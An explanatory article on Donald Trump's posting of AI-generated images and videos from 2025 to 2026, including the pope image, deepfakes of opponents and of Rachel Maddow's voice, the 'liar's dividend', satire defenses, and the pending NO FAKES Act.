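Pope Francis died on April 21, 2025, and Trump flew to Italy for the funeral. On April 29, a reporter asked Trump who he wanted as the next pope. "I'd like to be pope. That would be my number one choice," he said. He then said he had no preference and praised a cardinal from New York, apparently Timothy Dolan. Republican Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina played along and urged the cardinals to keep an open mind.

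On the night of May 2, Trump's Truth Social account posted a picture of him wearing a white cassock, a miter and a gold cross, with one finger raised. The White House reposted it on X soon afterward, according to MPR News' *Catholic leaders criticize Trump for posting apparent AI photo of himself*. Cardinals were already gathering in Rome for the May 7 start of the conclave, the closed meeting that elects a pope.

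The New York State Catholic Conference, which represents the state's bishops, wrote that there was "nothing clever or funny about this image." It reminded Trump that Catholics had just buried Francis and told him, "Do not mock us." Bishop Thomas Paprocki of Springfield, Illinois, said the picture mocked God, the Church and the papacy, and that Trump owed an apology.

Dolan, who was friendly with Trump and sat on his Religious Liberty Commission, was milder. In Rome on May 4 he told reporters he hoped Trump "didn't have anything to do with that." Asked whether the image offended him, he said "it wasn't good" and used the Italian phrase *brutta figura*, a bad impression, according to USCCB's *AI image of Trump as pope was 'not good,' cardinal tells reporters* (2025). Bishop Robert Barron of Minnesota, another member of the commission, called it "a bad joke" but saw no disdain for the Church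 in it.

Several Catholics defended Trump, according to Catholic News Agency's *Trump dismisses criticism of AI image of him as pope* (2025). Bill Donohue of the Catholic League, which campaigns against anti-Catholic prejudice, called the image "dumb, but not bigoted." Joshua Mercer of CatholicVote, a group that had run advertisements for Trump, said it was obviously meant to be funny and that memes of famous people as pope had been going around all week. Vice President JD Vance, a convert to Catholicism, said he was generally "fine with people telling jokes." Mercer and Donohue have a good case that Trump was not attacking Catholicism, but this does not answer the New York bishops, who complained largely about joking during a period of mourning.

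Reporters asked Trump about the image of him as pope on May 5, at an Oval Office event about the National Football League draft (The American Presidency Project, *Remarks on the 2027 National Football League Draft*, 2025). When one said that some Catholics were unhappy, Trump replied that "they can't take a joke," then said she must mean "the fake news media," because "the Catholics loved it." He said, "I had nothing to do with it," and that somebody had made the picture, maybe with AI, and put it on the internet. He said he had seen it only "last evening."

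He also said that Melania Trump, who is Catholic, "thought it was cute," and quoted her as saying, "Isn't that nice?" He joked that as pope he could not be married. The reporter then asked whether the post diminished the official White House account. "Give me a break," Trump said. "Somebody did it in fun." Nobody in the exchange asked him who had posted the picture on his own account.

### Who posts on Trump's account

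Trump denied both making the picture and posting it. There is no sign that he made it. His claim that he first saw it on Sunday evening is harder to assess, because his own account had posted it on Friday. If the claim is true, a member of his staff posted a picture of him as pope without showing it to him, and bishops criticized it for two days before he saw it.

Someone else may have posted the image, since other people use the account. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) thought it unlikely that Trump had posted it himself and called his denial factually plausible. The White House did not answer questions about who else posts there or who created the picture, according to The Independent's *Trump calls his AI pope image a ‘joke’*. About a month later, an unnamed White House official gave a partial answer, reported in The Independent's *Truth is revealed*. The official said Dan Scavino,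 a longtime aide, still had access to the account and worked on it with other staff, including Natalie Harp, one of Trump's closest aides. Trump dictated some posts to them and typed many of the most bombastic ones himself, particularly late at night and early in the morning.

A Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026 makes the denial less convincing. According to an extract in beSpacific's *The Late-Night Truth Social Storms That Offer a Window*, Harp brings Trump stacks of printed drafts, often recycled from other accounts, and posts the ones he approves, sometimes outside working hours. The Journal reported that Trump signs off on everything. If that routine was already in place in May 2025, he would have seen the pope image before it went up. But the report came a year later and doesn't establish what happened that Friday. The late hour of both posts doesn't show who made them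 either, since Trump and Harp both post at night. The Journal's sources were more definite about a similar picture from 2026 of Trump as a Christ-like figure, which they said Harp had posted at Trump's direction.

### Authorship, consent and deception

Avital and Vromen, who made the Gaza video, have described how they worked. Nobody has publicly established who made the pope image. Avital and Vromen say they never agreed to Trump's use of their work, but that complaint would fall under copyright law, if any law, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act concerns the consent of the person shown. The pope image shows only Trump, who defended it. The Gaza video shows Netanyahu and Musk, as well as Trump, in scenes that never happened.

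Neither post was likely to convince people that it showed real events. CJR described the AI material Trump was sharing as mostly "obviously, cartoonishly fake." People instead doubted whether the president had really posted it. Some commenters suspected a hack after the Gaza video, and the fact-check *President Trump Did Post An AI Image Of Himself Dressed As Pope* (Schenk, 2025) confirmed that the pope post was genuine. The Gaza video could still mislead viewers about its origin, because Trump posted it without explaining that it began as a joke by two outsiders.

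Avital said that if a week's work had gone into the video instead of eight hours, viewers would not have been able to tell it from filmed footage, a stage he called the "danger point" (Nolan (2025), in *Trump Gaza AI video creators*). He later called for a ban on AI for political purposes, according to Reuters' *'Ban AI for political use,' says co-creator of Trump Gaza AI video* (2025). Such a ban would have covered his own satire. John Wihbey, who directs a laboratory on AI and media at Northeastern University, also thought the greater test would come if Trump posted photorealistic images of events that had not happened.

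The golden idol in the Gaza video offended Christians, as did the pope image's mockery of the papacy. The video also offended people who could lose their homes. Trump could plausibly say the pope image was a joke, since he had made the same joke aloud three days earlier and had no prospect of becoming pope. That defense is much weaker for the video, because he had proposed taking over Gaza and his spokeswoman answered questions about the video by promoting that plan.

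## AI posts about opponents, policy and Trump himself since July 2025

The fact-checking site PolitiFact counted 36 AI posts on Trump's Truth Social account between his inauguration in January 2025 and late October. In *The AI president*, Tuquero (2025) classified 21 as promoting Trump or his administration, 12 as degrading his opponents and three as pushing a policy message. One of the policy posts followed criticism of Trump's decision to accept a luxury jet from Qatar. It showed the Statue of Liberty, a gift from France, wearing a sign that read "gift from a foreign nation."

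The best count for 2026 is a Financial Times analysis carried by The Irish Times (2026). It found at least 75 AI posts by late May, though its method probably missed some. Only eight were from April, and 57 were from the first three weeks of May.

The May figure is well out of date, and nobody appears to have published a full tally since. On July 26 Trump posted more than 40 AI images in a few hours, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 'insane' AI image posting spree alarms onlookers* (2026). That is more than PolitiFact had found in nine months. News.de's *Donald Trump*, a German report, reported another burst of 61 images and raised questions about the role of Natalie Harp, the aide who brings him draft posts.

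Some of these posts appear too quickly to have been written one at a time, so someone presumably prepared them beforehand. At 5:20 p.m. on May 9, Trump's account posted a picture of him looking through binoculars at burning warships. Nine seconds later it posted a caricature of Illinois Governor JB Pritzker surrounded by fast food, and more images followed over the next 16 minutes. In 2025, about two-thirds of the AI images and videos that NBC News examined for *On Truth Social, Trump has embraced AI media to attack foes* were direct posts, and the rest were reposts from other accounts. It was often unclear who had made the images and videos.

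### Mockery of opponents

On July 20, 2025, Trump posted a video in which law enforcement officers drag and handcuff former President Barack Obama while Trump watches, smiling. About an hour later he posted another, of men in suits standing handcuffed in front of the Capitol. His account also posted an image of Senator Adam Schiff in handcuffs that year. Because Trump appoints the attorney general, a fantasy about jailing his opponents can sound like a threat when he posts it, even though few people would have believed that Obama was really under arrest, since news organizations would have reported it.

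Trump posted his most shared AI video of 2025 on September 29, two days before a government shutdown. It shows House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries in a sombrero and handlebar mustache, with mariachi music playing, while Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer appears to say "Nobody likes Democrats." Users reshared it 19,400 times. Jeffries called it racist. The video promoted a claim that Democrats were shutting down the government to give illegal immigrants free health care, which Tuquero reported was false. Viewers can recognize the video as fake and still believe the claim. The same applies to a video in which Representative Nancy Pelosi appears to complain that she no longer gets insider information for her stock trades. The allegation that she traded on such information is unproven.

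On October 18, as millions of people joined "No Kings" protests against what they saw as Trump's authoritarian behavior, he posted a video of himself wearing a crown and flying a fighter jet. According to TIME, the jet has "King Trump" on its side and drops what looks like excrement on protesters. Digital Journal identified the soundtrack as Kenny Loggins's "Danger Zone." House Speaker Mike Johnson defended the post two days later, saying, "He is using satire to make a point."

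In February 2026, Trump's account posted a video with claims about voter fraud in the 2020 election. The video ended with a clip depicting Barack and Michelle Obama as apes, an old racist insult against Black people. Trump deleted the post after a backlash, Boak (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump posts AI superhero memes as low approval on the economy*. He said he "didn't see the whole thing" and "didn't make a mistake," and he refused to apologize. It is plausible that he missed the end of the video, which would explain how the clip got onto his account, but that is a poor reason not to apologize to the Obamas.

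### Trump as Jesus, or as a doctor

Trump's account has shown him as a military commander in gold armor and as an action hero with a machine gun, and the White House has posted pictures of him as Superman and a Jedi. A picture of him as a figure resembling Jesus caused him the most trouble with his own supporters. He posted it in April 2026 and had deleted it by early June, according to Malay Mail (2026).

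Some of his most prominent allies on the religious right objected. He answered that the image was "supposed to be me as a doctor, making people better." Boak pointed out that the figure wore biblical robes and had light coming from his hands. Trump's explanation is hard to accept, though someone glancing at the picture on a phone might conceivably see a doctor. A year earlier, when people complained about the image of him as pope, he said they couldn't take a joke and left it up for days. This time he removed the picture and denied that it was religious.

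### Fakes that could pass as real

Most of these posts are obviously fake, but several are not. The clearest example on Trump's own account in 2025 is the "medbed" video from September. Medbeds are imaginary hospital beds that, according to a conspiracy theory, can cure diseases. The video imitated a Fox News segment and showed Trump promoting them. Viewers had reason to take it seriously because it looked like a familiar news program, showed the president speaking and came from his account. Someone who was ill and believed it might have put off real treatment.

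Trump later deleted the video. When a reporter asked what he meant to communicate with it, White House Press Secretary Karoline Leavitt said that he "likes to share memes" and to repost things he sees. She did not say whether he had known it was fake. If he did not recognize a fabricated video of himself, other viewers could easily have made the same mistake. Satire would be a weak defense, because it is hard to see whom the video mocked.

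In January 2026, the White House account posted a realistic but altered photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney who had been among the protesters in Minnesota. The altered version showed her crying, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem's account had already posted the original, so people could compare the two. Without the original, Levy Armstrong would have had only her own word to show that the White House's version was fake.

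This goes further than dressing a politician in a sombrero, because the arrest and setting were real and the White House changed only her apparent reaction. A viewer could not tell from the picture that it was a joke. Fortune (2026), which carried the same Associated Press report, said the picture was raising new alarms about how the administration blurs the line between real and fake. Misinformation experts feared that such images would make people distrust genuine ones.

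Trump may also have posted fabricated war footage. In *Hot Type*, Cuda (2026) printed a still from what she called AI "footage" of bombs hitting oil tanks and refineries on Iran's Kharg Island, and said Trump had posted it on Truth Social. No other outlet seems to have described the clip, so it is unclear how convincing it was or whether he labeled it. If he presented it as real, the post would be among the most serious cases, because the United States was at war with Iran and people had good reason to look to the president for news of an attack.

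In a better-documented example from November 2026, Trump shared a video that combined clips of his trip to China with narration in an AI copy of Rachel Maddow's voice. Maddow is a liberal television host and one of his best-known critics. The narration said that Chinese people love Trump. In the caption, another user said the video would show "what really happened in China." According to *Maddow Reveals Embarrassing Truth About Trump’s Video of Her* (Kimmins, 2026), Maddow told her viewers that she had never covered the subject and never would. She called the video "fake AI slop," using the common term for low-quality, mass-produced AI content.

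Maddow's staff reported the video to TikTok, which removed the profile of the user who had posted it there. That user had published dozens of videos imitating her voice. The copy on Truth Social was still up when she discussed it on air, and the White House did not answer questions about why Trump had shared it. Although the video insults nobody, it is deceptive because it attributes praise for Trump to one of his critics, which makes the praise more persuasive than it would be from an anonymous supporter.

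The Maddow video was made without her permission. In September 2026, Trump shared an advertisement for Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored mortgage company, narrated by an AI copy of his own voice. The Daily Beast reported that a small notice at the bottom described the audio as AI-generated and "used with permission."

On December 3, 2026, Trump reposted *It's a Wonderful America*, a parody of the 1946 film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have become if he had never been born. In the parody, an AI version of Trump says, "Maybe I made a mistake. Maybe I should have never taken this job." An AI Ronald Reagan then shows him a country called "Democratville," where Joe Biden is still president and lets an autopen, a machine that reproduces signatures, do his work. The AI Reagan assures Trump that he made people pay attention.

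The video's maker, an account called The United Spot, describes its videos as satire and parody, according to James (2026), in *Trump Questions Becoming President in AI Video*. Trump shared the video at 7:06 p.m. A minute later he added "Wow!" above a screenshot showing the words "Parody account" beside the maker's name, according to an archive of his posts (Trump, 2026). His AI posts usually include less disclosure than this. The video could still mislead someone who saw only the opening lines, which sound like a confession of regret, and Newsweek told its readers that Trump had not spoken them.

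Three days later he posted another video that appeared to be AI-generated, showing babies talking and saluting soldiers. He wrote "So cute!!!", according to Raw Story's *'So cute!' Trump gushes over seemingly fake video of talking babies* (2026).

### "Just blame AI"

Fakes can also make real events easier to deny. On September 1, 2025, a video circulated that appeared to show someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. Trump had made no public appearances for several days, and some people online claimed that he had died. A White House official told Time magazine that the footage showed a contractor doing regular maintenance.

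The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News showed Trump the video in the Oval Office. "That's probably AI-generated," Trump said, as Fortune (2025) reported. He said the windows were bulletproof, weighed about 600 pounds each and did not open, and that his wife had complained about the lack of fresh air. His staff had already treated the footage as genuine, though he may not have known that.

Trump then said AI was both good and bad because people could create things with it, but also because "If something happens really bad, just blame AI." He added, "If something happens, it's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." He was probably half joking, but he was describing what scholars call the "liar's dividend": the more fakes people see, the easier it becomes to dismiss a true recording as fake.

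In the same exchange, Trump marveled at an AI video that showed him growing from a baby into an adult, and called the technology "a little bit scary." His account had shared a video like that on July 4, and it published 15 more AI posts in the seven weeks after the exchange. If Trump wanted the public to trust real footage of him, he would have good reason to post fewer convincing fakes, or at least to label them.

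### Satire, memes and direct communication

The administration has mostly defended the posts as humor. In July 2025, the White House wrote on X that nothing in the Constitution stopped it from posting "banger memes," Tuquero reported. Supporters have long argued that Trump exaggerates on purpose to provoke his critics and dominate the conversation, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump floods Truth Social with AI images targeting Iran*. Axios' *Trump's AI memes testing limits between satire and misinformation* (2025) reported that some Republicans have begun to release their own AI videos as parody and harmless fun.

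They have a point about much of this material. Political cartoonists have drawn presidents as kings and opponents as animals for centuries, and nobody needs a warning label to know that a picture of Trump walking beside a handcuffed alien is fake. Democrats make memes too. Joe Biden's White House embraced images of him with lasers for eyes, partly to answer questions about his age. Trump's White House is also right that the Constitution protects much tasteless humor.

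The constitutional argument is about whether Trump has the right to post these things, but most critics are asking whether he should. The word "satire" fits the "King Trump" video, in which he exaggerates the protesters' own accusation, even if many people found the result disgusting. It doesn't fit the medbed video or the altered photograph, which have no visible joke. Katherine Ognyanova, a communication professor at Rutgers University, thinks the ambiguity is useful to Trump because the videos attract attention and he can say they were only a joke if anyone asks.

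The White House has also called Truth Social a way for Trump to communicate "directly and authentically" with the public and share his thoughts in real time. That is hard to reconcile with his statements that he had nothing to do with the pope image and had not watched all of the video that ended with the Obamas.

Ognyanova warned that a deepfake can harm the reputation of the person it depicts and take a lot of effort to debunk. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told the Financial Times that realistic AI content can change how people see someone even after they learn that it is fake. If he is right, a label or a later deletion would help Levy Armstrong or Maddow less than it might seem. His point applies less to unrealistic images, such as a cartoon of Pritzker with a pile of hamburgers.

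Nora Benavidez of the advocacy group Free Press called Trump's AI posts a "strategic distraction" from the Iran war and the cost of living, according to Malay Mail. It is hard to know whether anyone planned them that way. Walter Scheirer of the University of Notre Dame explained them differently, saying Trump needs to attract attention to initiatives he believes are successful.

The political benefit of these posts is uncertain. The administration's social media accounts gained more than 16 million followers in the first months of the term, a White House official said in a report carried by PBS. Over Labor Day weekend in 2026, Trump and the White House posted an unusually large number of memes, including a video of him as a superhero building a border wall and factories with a magic ring. Kevin Madden, a Republican strategist, said such posts could energize Trump's base but would not win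 over voters worried about prices. In a July AP-NORC poll, 33% of adults approved of Trump's performance and 15% strongly approved, with strong approval down from 22% shortly after he took office. The memes have not visibly made him more popular, although a poll cannot show what his ratings would have been without them.

### The NO FAKES Act

No federal law specifically forbids a nonsexual deepfake of a politician. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not apply to any of the posts described here, because none shows nudity or sexual conduct. A politician could sue for defamation, but that requires a false statement that people would take as fact, and viewers would not believe that Jeffries actually wore the sombrero shown in the video. Some states restrict deepfakes around elections.

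Congress is considering a broader bill, the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act, or NO FAKES Act. It would give people a federal intellectual property right in their voice and likeness, according to McDermott's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported that online platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed. Unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the bill would apply whether or not a deepfake shows nudity.

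The bill is meant for everyone, not just celebrities. According to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026), Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, said that "artists and songwriters," students and "everyday Americans" all deserved protection from deceptive deepfakes. The bill's exceptions for satire and similar uses would matter a great deal for Trump's posts. Lawyers could defend the Jeffries and "King Trump" videos as satire with some confidence. *It's a Wonderful America* would also have a good claim, since its maker presents it as parody.

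Maddow would have a much stronger case. The video used her voice without permission to narrate a false news story, and it did not make fun of her or comment on her work. Truth Social would be one of the platforms required to respond to her complaint. The altered photograph of Levy Armstrong is harder to classify, because the original was a real picture of her and the White House changed only her expression. A court would have to decide whether the altered version is a replica of her.

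The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act on June 18, 2026. In mid-July the bill was awaiting consideration by the full Senate, according to *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act* (Siler, 2026).
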